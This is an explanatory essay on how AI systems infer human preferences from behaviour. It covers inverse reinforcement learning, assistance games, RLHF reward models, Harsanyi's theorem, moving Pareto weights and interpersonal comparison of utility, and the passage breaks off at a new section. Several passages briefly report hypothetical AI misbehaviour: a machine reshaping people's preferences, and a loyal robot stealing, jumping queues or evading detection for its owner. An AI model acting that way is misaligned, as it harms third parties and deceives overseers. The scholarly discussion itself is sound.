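# Inferring human preferences from behaviour when people differ, change and compare themselves with others

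## How does a machine learn one person's preferences from behaviour?

Preference inference is the problem of working out what people want from what they do. Economists have long inferred preferences from purchases and other choices. The problem matters in artificial intelligence because a machine that acts for someone needs an objective, and people are poor at writing theirs down. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the usual way of building AI systems the "standard model", in which a designer supplies a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argued that this approach works for Go but fails in the open world, where there is very little chance that anyone can state the objective completely and correctly.

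Russell proposed a replacement in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and restated it in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. It rests on three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as it can, it starts out not knowing what they are, and whatever it learns about them ultimately comes from human behaviour. Russell's definition of behaviour includes commands, permissions, inaction and even the objects and institutions that people have made. A machine that is unsure what a person wants has reason to ask, and Russell cites a proof that it has no incentive to resist being switched off.

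He also lists problems the scheme leaves open. One is aggregation, or how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person. He includes here relative preferences, which concern how one stands compared with others, and the difficulty of comparing one person's gains with another's. A separate problem is plasticity, which means that preferences change with experience. Should a machine help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two? And what stops it from moulding people to be easier to satisfy? Russell's slides for a Berkeley lecture, *The Future of AI*, add pride, rivalry and envy. All of these complicate a simpler case, in which one person with settled preferences acts and a machine watches.

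### Utility and its scale

A preference, in this literature, is a ranking of possible outcomes. It must cover risky prospects as well as certain ones, because most actions have uncertain results. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a person's ranking obeys certain axioms (such as transitivity, which means that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), each outcome can be given a number such that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected number, meaning the average weighted by probability. These numbers are the person's utility function.

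Suppose Ana prefers a concert to a film and a film to an evening at home. This ranks the options but doesn't show how far apart they are in value. To measure that, an analyst offers her choices between the film for certain and a gamble that gives her the concert with probability *p* and an evening at home otherwise. Suppose she is indifferent when *p* is 0.7. If the concert has a value of 1 and home has a value of 0, the film's value must be 0.7. But the 1 and 0 are arbitrary, and an analyst who starts from 30 and 10 gets 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 24 for the film and predicts exactly the same behaviour.

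| Option | Scale A | Scale B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concert | 1 | 30 |
| Film | 0.7 | 24 |
| Home | 0 | 10 |
| Coin toss between concert and home | 0.5 | 20 |

If $U$ represents someone's preferences, then so does $aU + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$, so the analyst chooses the zero and the unit. The ratios between gaps are the same on both scales, and the film lies seven tenths of the way from home to the concert on each. "The concert is worth three times as much as staying home" is true on scale B, but only because of where the analyst put the zero. If the concert scored 30 for Ana and 1 for her brother, we still couldn't tell which of them would enjoy it more.

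### From choices to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a machine receives numerical rewards for what it does and learns to collect more of them. The reward function that generates them is a utility function in a form that a learning machine can use, with a score for each step or response. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the reverse problem of finding a reward function from behaviour that is optimal for it.

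Usually, more than one reward function fits a person's behaviour. A reward of zero for everything, for example, makes every course of action optimal, so it fits whatever the person did, and many more plausible functions fit too. Early methods used a rule of thumb to pick one candidate. In *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead combined prior knowledge with the observed actions to give each candidate a probability.

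The assumption that people act optimally causes more trouble. In Russell's example, a chess player loses a game, so the player must have made a mistake somewhere. A machine that watches the losing move and assumes flawless play would have to conclude that the player wanted to lose.

The common remedy is to assume that people choose well on average and err at random. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the chance that a person picks option $c$ from a set $C$ as

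$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

where $r$ is the reward function and $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random; as $\beta$ grows, the person almost always picks the best option. The literature calls this Boltzmann rationality, after the distribution in physics that has the same form.

A single observed choice then moves the machine's beliefs by Bayes' rule. Say Ana's lunch menu has curry and fish pie, and the machine entertains two hypotheses. On the curry hypothesis, curry is worth 2 to her and pie 0. On the pie hypothesis, curry is worth 0 and pie 1, a milder taste. The machine gives each a probability of one half and takes $\beta$ to be 1. Ana orders curry. The curry hypothesis gave that order a probability of $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$, and the pie hypothesis $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$. So the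 probability of the curry hypothesis rises from 0.5 to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.27} \approx 0.77.$$

The next day she orders the pie, and the probability of the curry hypothesis drops to about 0.35. She has now chosen each dish once, but a preference for pie is more probable, because someone who liked curry as much as the curry hypothesis assumes would rarely choose the pie. Under this model, consistent choices are evidence of a strong preference.

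The accuracy of that inference depends on the value of $\beta$. With $\beta = 10$, the first lunch alone would have raised the probability of the curry hypothesis above 99.99%, so a machine that overestimates how reliably a person chooses what they prefer treats one mistaken choice as near proof. Doubling every reward while halving $\beta$ leaves every probability in the formula unchanged, so choices cannot show whether Ana orders curry so regularly because she loves it or because she chooses carefully. The unit of the reward scale is still arbitrary, and fixing $\beta$ at 1 only makes this less obvious.

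The formula also needs the set $C$, which the machine often has to guess. Jeon and colleagues point out that much behaviour is a choice among options that nobody listed. A person who hits a robot's off button could have left it alone, so the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do had a low reward. Shoes in a neat row by the door are evidence too, since someone could have left them in a heap. But if the kitchen had run out of pie, Ana's choice of curry isn't evidence of her taste, and a machine that doesn't know the pie had run out will learn something false.

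Allowing for random error partly solves the problem of the chess player. A blunder now has a small probability even for someone who wants to win, so one lost game no longer proves a wish to lose. But a beginner who falls into the same trap every week is not erring at random, and the model will gradually infer that the beginner likes the trap. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, citing findings from psychology that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, misjudge small probabilities and answer differently when the same question is worded differently. Russell concludes that the machine has to account for how people actually think. It is unclear how far it can, since a proof shows that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes.

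### When the person knows that the machine is watching

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person acts alone while a machine watches. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues objected in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that this rules out teaching. Making coffee efficiently is a bad way to show a robot how to do it. A person who wanted the robot to learn would slow down, explain, and point out where the spare beans are.

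Their alternative, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same world and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Here $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the two players' actions, and $\theta$ stands for the human's preferences. Only the human knows $\theta$, so the robot starts with a probability distribution over it and updates that distribution as the human acts. Both players gain when the robot knows more about $\theta$, which gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn without anyone having to write either into the objective. The robot also doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own, so it can learn that the human wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

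An example in the paper shows how this changes the meaning of an action. A person values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1 - \theta$. The person first makes two items, in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, a very slight preference for staples. Someone acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. If the robot assumes the person is acting this way, it infers only that $\theta$ is below one half, estimates it at 0.25 on average, and makes 90 staples. Those are worth 45.9 to the person, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. The person therefore does better by giving up 0.02 and making one of each, provided the robot interprets this as a signal that the two items are about equally good.

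When both sides play optimally, the person makes one of each if $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. At the lower limit, 92 staples worth $1-\theta$ each have the same total value over the two rounds as 51 pairs worth 1 each.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea on a navigation task in a grid world, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. Robots learned more from instructive demonstrations than from expert ones on every measure. However, the test used algorithms in place of people, and the optimal solutions assume that the person and the robot can agree on their strategies beforehand, which the researchers call infeasible in reality. If a person is teaching and the robot treats the demonstration as ordinary behaviour, or the reverse, the robot misinterprets what the person does.

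For a long time, computation was the other obstacle. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the approach up to building houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. People in its study needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings with the trained assistant's help. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution that a robot can compute while it works, for problems in which a single step can resolve its uncertainty. These are advances on toy examples with staples, but still some way from an assistant that serves someone throughout their life.

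### The version in wide use

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form of preference inference that reached the public, asks people to compare outputs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and said which they preferred. They describe their setting as a special case of the assistance game in which the human's only move is to state a preference. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT.

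1. Contractors write good responses to sample prompts, and engineers fine-tune a language model to imitate them.
2. The model generates several responses to each of a larger set of prompts (between four and nine, for InstructGPT), and contractors rank them.
3. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to give every response a score that predicts those rankings.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards responses that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the model of step 1.

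The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))\big)}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A response that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. The formula is the same as in the lunch example, with two options and $\beta$ set to 1. Adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities, so Ouyang and colleagues shift the scores until the contractors' own demonstrations average zero.

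The method worked well by its own measure. Contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. It is less clear what the scores measure, because users wrote most of the prompts, while contractors followed detailed instructions to judge what a user probably wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mainly about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

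RLHF has since become one method among several. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it in a wider family that includes direct alignment algorithms, which train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. He expects people to remember RLHF as the step that led to the other kinds of reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. The assumption about human choice has lasted. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes Boltzmann rationality as the standard model, with one fixed $\beta$ for all the feedback. That is evidence about researchers' habits, but it doesn't establish how much weight any developer now gives to human comparisons.

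### Where the three assumptions enter

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that most alignment methods take preferences to be "static" and "asocial". The notation reflects both assumptions, as well as the assumption of a single person. The reward $r(c)$ has no subscript for a person or a date, and $c$ describes only what happens to one diner.

From the two earlier lunches, one curry and one pie, the machine inferred that the person's taste for curry was probably not strong. If instead Ana ordered the curry and her brother the pie, and each has a strong preference, the machine needs a separate $r_i$ for each person $i$. But the reward model in RLHF pools the contractors' comparisons and fits one $r$ to them all. Contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and the formula treats their disagreements as noise. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*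 (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that assistance games can accommodate several people, though people who share a robot may have reason to mislead it.

Suppose instead that Ana ordered both meals, thirteen years apart, and stopped liking curry in between. Then the machine needs $r_{i,t}$, where $t$ is the date. The 2016 assistance game draws $\theta$ once, at the start, from a set of "static reward parameters", so Bayes' rule treats both orders as evidence about the same $\theta$.

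The last assumption, that Ana's reward depends only on what she gets, is harder to spot. She may have chosen the pie because it was the most expensive dish on the menu and her colleagues had all ordered curry. Utility theory allows this, since an outcome can include what other people eat, and so can the state $s$ in an assistance game. The assumption enters when a designer describes the options, usually without including what the colleagues get. If the description includes this, the reward becomes $r_{i,t}(c_i, c_{-i})$, where $c_{-i}$ is what everyone else gets, and any dish the machine serves to a colleague affects how well it has served Ana.

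## Should a machine that serves many people maximise a weighted sum of their utilities?

Suppose a machine has learned a separate utility function for Ana, her brother Ben and everyone else it serves. It still needs a way to choose between options when these people want different things. The obvious way is to add up their utilities. Jeremy Bentham, who founded utilitarianism, said to sum the good and bad effects of an act over everyone it affected. But Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham gave no argument for summing in particular. Economists later abandoned the sum because they doubted that anyone could measure and compare people's utilities. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, revived it with a theorem that derives a weighted sum without assuming that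 utilities should be added.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Take a fixed group of people and a list of possible outcomes. Anything the machine does amounts to a lottery, which gives each outcome some probability. The theorem has four premises:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the expected-utility axioms, so each person $i$ has a utility function $U_i$.
- The group's ranking, which the machine is supposed to follow, obeys the same axioms.
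- Everyone agrees on the probabilities.
- The Pareto principle holds. If everyone finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, so does the group, and if someone also strictly prefers A, the group strictly prefers A.

Given these premises, some set of positive weights $w_i$ makes the group's ranking the same as a ranking by expected

$$W = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_nU_n.$$

The proof starts from the fact that the group has a utility function of its own, $W$, because its ranking obeys the axioms. If each person has the same expected utility from one lottery as from another, everyone is indifferent between the two, and by the Pareto principle the group is too. So the group's value for a lottery depends only on the list of everyone's expected utilities.

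Next, if a fair coin decides between two lotteries, a person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities from the two lotteries, and the same is true of the group. So the group's value for the list (0.5, 0.5) must be halfway between its values for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The same reasoning works for a biased coin. Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property everywhere, and the constant does not affect the ranking. Finally, if some option is better for Ana and leaves everyone else as they were, the group must prefer it, so Ana's weight is positive.

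To see what goes wrong with a different rule, suppose Ana and Ben's household robot has one concert ticket. Each of them values going at 1 and staying at home at 0. The robot could also sell the ticket and buy them both a takeaway, which each values at 0.4.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum | Lower of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana gets the ticket | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben gets the ticket | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
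| Takeaway for both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Coin toss for the ticket | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 or 0.5 |

Say the designers want the robot to look after whoever does worst, so it maximises the lower of the two utilities. If the robot scores each final outcome this way and then averages, the coin toss scores 0, because either Ana or Ben always ends up with nothing. The robot then buys the takeaway, although both of them would rather toss for the ticket, and this violates the Pareto principle. If the robot instead takes the lower of their expected utilities, the toss scores 0.5 and beats the takeaway. But the robot then values a toss between two options at 0.5 while valuing each option at 0, which violates the expected-utility axioms.

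The weights depend on the units of the utility scales. Doubling all of Ana's numbers and halving her weight changes nothing, so the theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Choosing them would require some way of comparing one person's gain with another's. The theorem concerns a single set of preferences, so it doesn't conflict with Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns rules that must work for every possible set. The weighted sum also counts spiteful preferences, although Harsanyi wanted to exclude them.

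Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove a related result without assuming a group ranking. A policy is a complete plan for what a machine will do after anything it might observe, and it is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another. We can plot each policy as a point, with Ana's expected utility on one axis and Ben's on the other. Since the machine can choose between policies at random, the points fill a shape with no dents in it, and the Pareto-optimal policies lie on its upper right edge. At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights for which the policy maximises the weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's expected utilities.

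A weighted sum can favour sharing, but only when the shared option is worth enough to the people sharing it. In the ticket example, the edge is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The takeaway, at (0.4, 0.4), lies below that line, so the robot would not choose it under any weights. If the takeaway were worth 0.6 to each of them, it would lie above the line, and the robot would choose it whenever Ana's weight was between 0.4 and 0.6.

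Pareto optimality only weakly constrains how a machine divides benefits between the parties. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, notes that serving one player and disregarding the other is Pareto-optimal, though no two nations would agree to it. The weights also don't guarantee that each side does better than it would with its own machine.

### Does the sum measure anyone's welfare?

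The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept the theorem's mathematics but deny that it supports utilitarianism. A utilitarian wants to maximise total welfare, but the theorem is about numbers that represent choices between gambles, and those numbers need not measure welfare.

In the earlier example, Ana was indifferent between a film for certain and a 70% chance of a concert, which put the film at 0.7. The film may give her 70% of the welfare that the concert would, or it may give her only 49% and she accepts it because she dislikes risk. If her utility in the second case is the square root of her welfare, she makes the same choices as in the first, since the square root of 0.49 is 0.7.

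The difference matters when the robot adds utilities across people. Suppose Ben has the same tastes and caution as Ana, and the robot can either raise Ana from an evening at home to the film or raise Ben from the film to the concert. Ana would gain 0.7 in utility and Ben 0.3, so the robot helps Ana. But Ana would gain 0.49 in welfare and Ben 0.51, so a utilitarian would help Ben. The robot is adding square roots of welfare, which gives priority to people who have less. Many philosophers would defend that priority, though it departs from utilitarianism.

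Greaves describes this criticism as the dominant view and argues against it. She thinks Sen and Weymark assume that "welfare" already had an exact scale before Harsanyi's work. People could say that the concert was better for Ana than the film, and the film better than staying at home. But in her view, there was no definite answer to whether the film was 49% or 70% of the way from staying at home to the concert, because nobody had settled what the numbers measured. Harsanyi proposed using gambles to settle this, and then asked what followed. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup", though she claims only tentatively that the word was indefinite.

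Her reply is more convincing for a machine that learns from choices than for moral philosophy in general, because such a machine has no separate measure of Ana's welfare that could conflict with its utility scale. But if its designers have another way to measure welfare that they trust, the square-root problem returns, and they have to decide whether Ana's caution about her own gambles should affect how much Ben gets.

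### The coin toss

With equal weights, the sum gives the same score to handing Ana the ticket, handing it to Ben and tossing a coin. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that the toss is better, because Ana and Ben have equal claims to the ticket and the toss gives both of them a chance. He was challenging the premise that the group's ranking must obey the expected-utility axioms. Those axioms may be good rules for one person's choices, but someone choosing only for themselves doesn't have to be fair between claimants.

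A robot that maximises the sum can toss a coin to break a tie, but even a slight difference in value removes the tie. If Ana's value for the ticket rises from 1 to 1.01, the robot gives it to her every time. Critch describes a version of this problem in negotiation, where two parties may want the exact midpoint of a straight edge, which weights alone cannot select. He suggests altering the utility functions very slightly so that the edge curves, which sacrifices a tiny amount of utility.

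One reply to Diamond is to describe the outcomes more fully. If Ben minds losing a fair coin toss less than learning that the robot simply gave the ticket to Ana, his utility function should include that difference. Suppose being passed over without a chance lowers his utility by 0.2. Then naming Ana gives a total of 0.8 and tossing the coin still gives 1, so the robot tosses the coin. This reply works well when people care about how the robot treats them, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks Ben deserves a chance whether or not he minds.

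A preference for tossing also causes a problem after the coin lands. Suppose Ana wins. The robot can now give her the ticket or toss again, and if it prefers a toss to either result, it should keep tossing forever. To stop, it has to take into account that Ben has already had his chance. People think about lotteries this way, and a machine can easily keep such a record. But the robot's ranking then depends on past chances as well as on what people will get, and the designers must specify how much past chances count.

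Others care more about equal results than equal chances, and they would choose the takeaway even though both Ana and Ben would prefer the toss. Greaves notes that anyone who values equality of well-being for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for lotteries. The theorem shows that people can reject the sum only if they give up one of its premises, and Diamond and the egalitarians give up different ones.

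### When people disagree about the facts

So far everyone has agreed on the probabilities, but people rarely do. Critch and Russell use a cake to show what happens when they disagree. A robot's two owners, again called Ana and Ben, value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Ana is 90% sure that it will be red and Ben is 90% sure that it will be green. They must agree on how the robot will divide the cake before anyone sees it.

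If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. Suppose it instead gives Ana the whole cake if it's red and Ben the whole cake if green. Ana and Ben each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this plan. Both prefer it to sharing, so a robot that respects their unanimous preference has to follow a plan that is effectively a bet on the colour.

A robot that sees the cake and then maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights cannot do this. If Ana's weight is $r$ and Ben's is $1-r$, giving Ana the whole cake scores $30r$, splitting it evenly scores 20 and giving Ben the whole cake scores $30(1-r)$. None of these scores depends on the cake's colour, so the robot gives Ana the cake if $r$ is above 2/3, gives it to Ben if $r$ is below 1/3 and splits it in between, whatever the colour. Ana and Ben cannot both expect 27 under any value of $r$.

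A more elaborate group ranking has a similar difficulty. Suppose the group has its own probability for red and its own value for each way of dividing the cake. The bet always gives the whole cake to one person or the other, so its value to the group is an average of the values of those two outcomes. An average cannot be higher than both values, so the group can rank the bet above the even split only if it prefers giving one particular person the whole cake to sharing it evenly.

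Philippe Mongin, an economist and philosopher, proved a general form of this in 1995. If people's tastes and beliefs both differ enough, and the group's ranking obeys the expected-utility axioms with a single set of probabilities, then the ranking can respect unanimous preferences only by copying one person's tastes and beliefs. The stricter Pareto principle in Harsanyi's theorem rules out copying too, because it requires the group to adopt the others' shared preference whenever that person is indifferent, and a copied ranking would rank the options equally.

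Mongin responded by questioning the Pareto principle, because people sometimes agree on an action only because they disagree about both what it will do and whether that would be good. He called this spurious unanimity. Suppose Ana and Ben both tell their robot to open a gate at the end of the garden. Ana wants more people to walk past the house and is 90% sure that the gate will bring them. Ben wants fewer and is 90% sure that the gate will send them another way. If each gains 1 from getting what they want and loses 1 from the opposite, each expects to gain 0.8. Yet one of them must be disappointed, and with equal weights the total gain is zero whatever the walkers do. If the noise and effort of opening the gate also reduce each person's gain by 0.1, the total is certain to be negative.

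Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argued, in Greaves's summary, that people have the last word on their own tastes, but that their beliefs about the facts do not deserve the same deference. On this view, the robot should take only the utilities from Ana and Ben and use the best probabilities it can get. It can then maximise Harsanyi's weighted sum again, with fixed weights. But it will sometimes refuse what everyone asks for, leaving the gate shut, or cutting the cake in half when both owners would rather have bet.

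### Giving more weight to whoever predicted better

Critch and Russell keep the Pareto principle and give up fixed weights. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, develop the same result and build a simple agent that behaves this way. A machine that is Pareto-optimal in the eyes of people with different beliefs must do two things. It judges how well an action serves each person by that person's own beliefs, updated on what the machine has seen. And it shifts weight towards the people whose beliefs predicted its observations better. If $P_j(o)$ is the probability that person $j$ gave to what the machine then observed, the new weight is

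$$w_j' = \frac{w_j\,P_j(o)}{\sum_k w_k\,P_k(o)}.$$

Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights. Ana gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.9, Ben gives it 0.3, and it rains. Ana's share is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Ben's is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing each share by their total of 0.6 gives new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If it had stayed dry, the shares would have been 0.05 and 0.35, and Ben's new weight would have been 0.875.

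The formula looks like Bayes' rule because the proof turns the weights into probabilities. In the proof, an imaginary hidden coin, weighted by $w_1$ and $w_2$, determines at the start which of two worlds the machine is in. In one world, events follow Ana's beliefs and only her utility counts, and in the other the same is true of Ben. The average result over these two worlds is the weighted sum that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises, so the best policy for this imaginary problem is Pareto-optimal for the real Ana and Ben. In the imaginary problem, rain is evidence for Ana's world, and Bayes' rule raises that world's probability from 0.5 to 0.75. Critch stresses that the coin is a fiction, and being right about the weather doesn't make Ana's wishes more correct.

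In the cake example, this rule produces the bet. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, Ana's weight rises to 0.9, and the robot gives her the whole cake because her weight is above 2/3. If they had disagreed less, with Ana 60% sure of red and Ben 60% sure of green, her weight would rise only to 0.6, and the robot would cut the cake in half whatever its colour. When people share the same beliefs, the weights never change, so Harsanyi's formula is a special case of this rule.

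Ana and Ben both have reason to agree to this policy because each expects to gain from it. Before the weather is known, Ana expects her weight after tomorrow to be 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125, or about 0.69. Ben, using his own forecast, expects his weight to be 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.875, which is also about 0.69. Russell writes in his lecture slides that everyone prefers this policy "because they think they are right". If the designers insisted on fixed weights, there would be another plan that both Ana and Ben preferred.

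It is much less clear that people would still accept the policy after thinking about where it leads. The weights compound, so if Ana and Ben make the same forecasts the next day and it rains again, Ana's weight rises to 0.9, and after ten such days it is about 59,000 times Ben's. People who bet on the weather usually stake a sum they can afford to lose, but Ben is staking his share of all the robot's future help, including help unrelated to the weather, such as care when he is ill.

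The result also assumes that Ana and Ben know each other's beliefs and have decided not to change their own. Critch calls this assumption critical and recognises that it is often unrealistic. If Ana learned that Ben had seen a forecast she hadn't, she would want the information more than the bet, and might give up some of her weight to get it. People could also gain by misstating their beliefs. And once Ben has lost the bet, he has a reason to want the agreement changed. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the parties must remain willing to honour it after its bets are settled.

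The objection from spurious unanimity applies equally to the moving weights. Ana and Ben both like them because each expects the other to be wrong, which is also why they both wanted the gate open. Anyone who thinks the robot should leave the gate shut has the same grounds for rejecting the moving weights.

The proposal was meant for contracts between companies, or between nations that might otherwise race to build rival systems. Such parties have advisers, can limit the stakes and can walk away, so their consent to a bet counts for a lot. The argument is weaker for a machine that serves a whole population. Many people would never have agreed to the bet, and those with the least access to good information would tend to lose influence over the machine. For them, fixed weights and the best available probabilities seem easier to defend, even though some unanimous wishes would go unmet.

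### Impartial robots and loyal ones

Even with agreed probabilities and fixed weights, somebody has to decide whose utilities go into the sum. Under Russell's principles, the machine should realise human preferences, not only its owner's. His slides for the talk *Provably Beneficial AI* list "the Somalia problem" among the difficulties of serving many humans. In this story, a family's robot works out that people in Somalia need its help far more than the family needs dinner, so it leaves. In the version Northeastern University reported in *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)*, the robot leaves for Sudan.

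Suppose that, on some common scale, an evening of the robot's cooking and cleaning is worth 1 to Ana, and an evening of its work in a famine clinic is worth 100 to the people there. With equal weights, the robot has calculated correctly that it should go to the clinic. But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't require equal weights, so a robot that gave Ana nearly all the weight would stay at home and still satisfy every premise of the theorem.

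Russell argues against such a loyal robot in *Human Compatible*, in passages that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*. If an owner cares nothing for other people, her robot might steal from online bank accounts for her. Making her legally liable would only teach the robot to avoid detection. Even a robot that never broke the law would jump queues and find countless other ways to benefit her at other people's expense, which would become intolerable if millions of robots did it. Russell thinks people exploit such loopholes less because they understand the moral principles behind the rules or aren't clever enough to find the loopholes.

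Russell accepts that no one would pay for a purely altruistic robot, so nobody would build one and it would help no one. He concludes that a robot needs some loyalty to its owner, perhaps in proportion to what she paid.

Hanson objects that any extra weight on the owner brings back the incentive to steal and jump queues. Any single weight high enough to solve the Somalia problem does make the robot jump queues. To keep the robot at home, Ana's weight must be more than 100 times a stranger's, and at that weight the robot will also push in front of a hundred people who each lose as much as Ana gains.

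Hanson favours loyal robots. He thinks Russell imagines a world in which only one person has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone has one, he argues, the other robots will watch for cheating and act together to discourage it, and robot servants will cause no more trouble than clever human servants do now. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about theft, because a theft has a victim with a reason to look for it. It is less persuasive about legal loopholes, because if every robot exploits them for its owner, the robots have little reason to stop one another, and people without robots lose out.

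One commenter on Hanson's review suggests that a machine could treat gains and losses relative to the status quo differently, which would let a designer separate helping strangers from harming them. Suppose the robot counts strangers' losses in full but their gains at one two-hundredth. The clinic now scores 0.5 against Ana's 1, so the robot stays at home. It also won't push past two people who would each lose as much as she gains. This is much closer to how people expect a decent employee to behave.

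It is also no longer a weighted sum, and it breaks the Pareto principle. Suppose a stranger wants the robot to take a risk for him, with an even chance that he gains 10 or loses 1, and Ana doesn't mind either way. The robot scores the possible gain at 0.025 and the possible loss at 0.5, so it refuses, although the stranger wants the risk and it would harm nobody else. Asking for his consent would solve this case, but not cases where the robot's actions affect thousands of people whom it cannot ask.

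Russell's other suggestion is to pay the owner. If society wants Ana's robot to spend its evenings in the clinic, it could compensate her for the lost service. Ana can then buy dinner, and a robot that is loyal to her can still help people in greater need. But the amount of help strangers get then depends on how much taxpayers and donors are willing to spend, rather than on the robot's decisions.

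## How can one person's gain be compared with another's?

Adding people's utilities requires a common unit. Suppose the household robot can arrange Ana and Ben's Saturday in four ways, x, y, z and w, and has learned how each of them values the options.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum | Sum with Ben's numbers × 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| z | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
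| w | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the original numbers, the robot chooses x. If it multiplies all of Ben's numbers by ten, it chooses y. The unit of Ben's scale is arbitrary, so the robot can't tell from his choices which set of numbers is right. When the robot served only Ben, the unit didn't matter because y came first for him on any scale, but it does matter when the robot adds his numbers to Ana's.

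### Strong feelings and steady choices

How often people make mistakes depends on both how much they care and how reliably they choose, so mistakes alone don't show who cares more. Say Ana picks her favourite of two dishes 88% of the time, and Ben picks his 73% of the time. If the robot takes the reliability $\beta$ to be 1 for both, it infers a gap in value of 2 between Ana's dishes and 1 between Ben's, and concludes that Ana cares twice as much. But Ben may be choosing in a hurry, and if his $\beta$ is 0.5, his gap is also 2.

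*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) describes the same ambiguity for annotators whose reliability varies from prompt to prompt. More data of the same kind doesn't help resolve it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, for any assumed rewards, some pattern of attention and default answers reproduces the observed comparisons exactly.

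According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating an annotator's reliability requires a calibration reward, meaning test questions for which the annotator's rewards are already known. Using this method to compare two people requires an assumption about how their rewards compare. For example, researchers could offer Ana and Ben cash prizes and see how reliably each picks the larger one, but this puts their rewards on a common scale only if an extra pound is worth the same to both. Response times and questions about strength of feeling give further evidence, but need a similar assumption.

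Many models compare people's gains implicitly. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) let utilities differ between users, which is a clear improvement on one reward function for everybody. But they keep all utilities between 0 and 1 and give every user the same $\beta$. If Ana's choices are steadier than Ben's, their model therefore implies that the options differ more in utility for her than for him.

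### Can anyone make the comparison?

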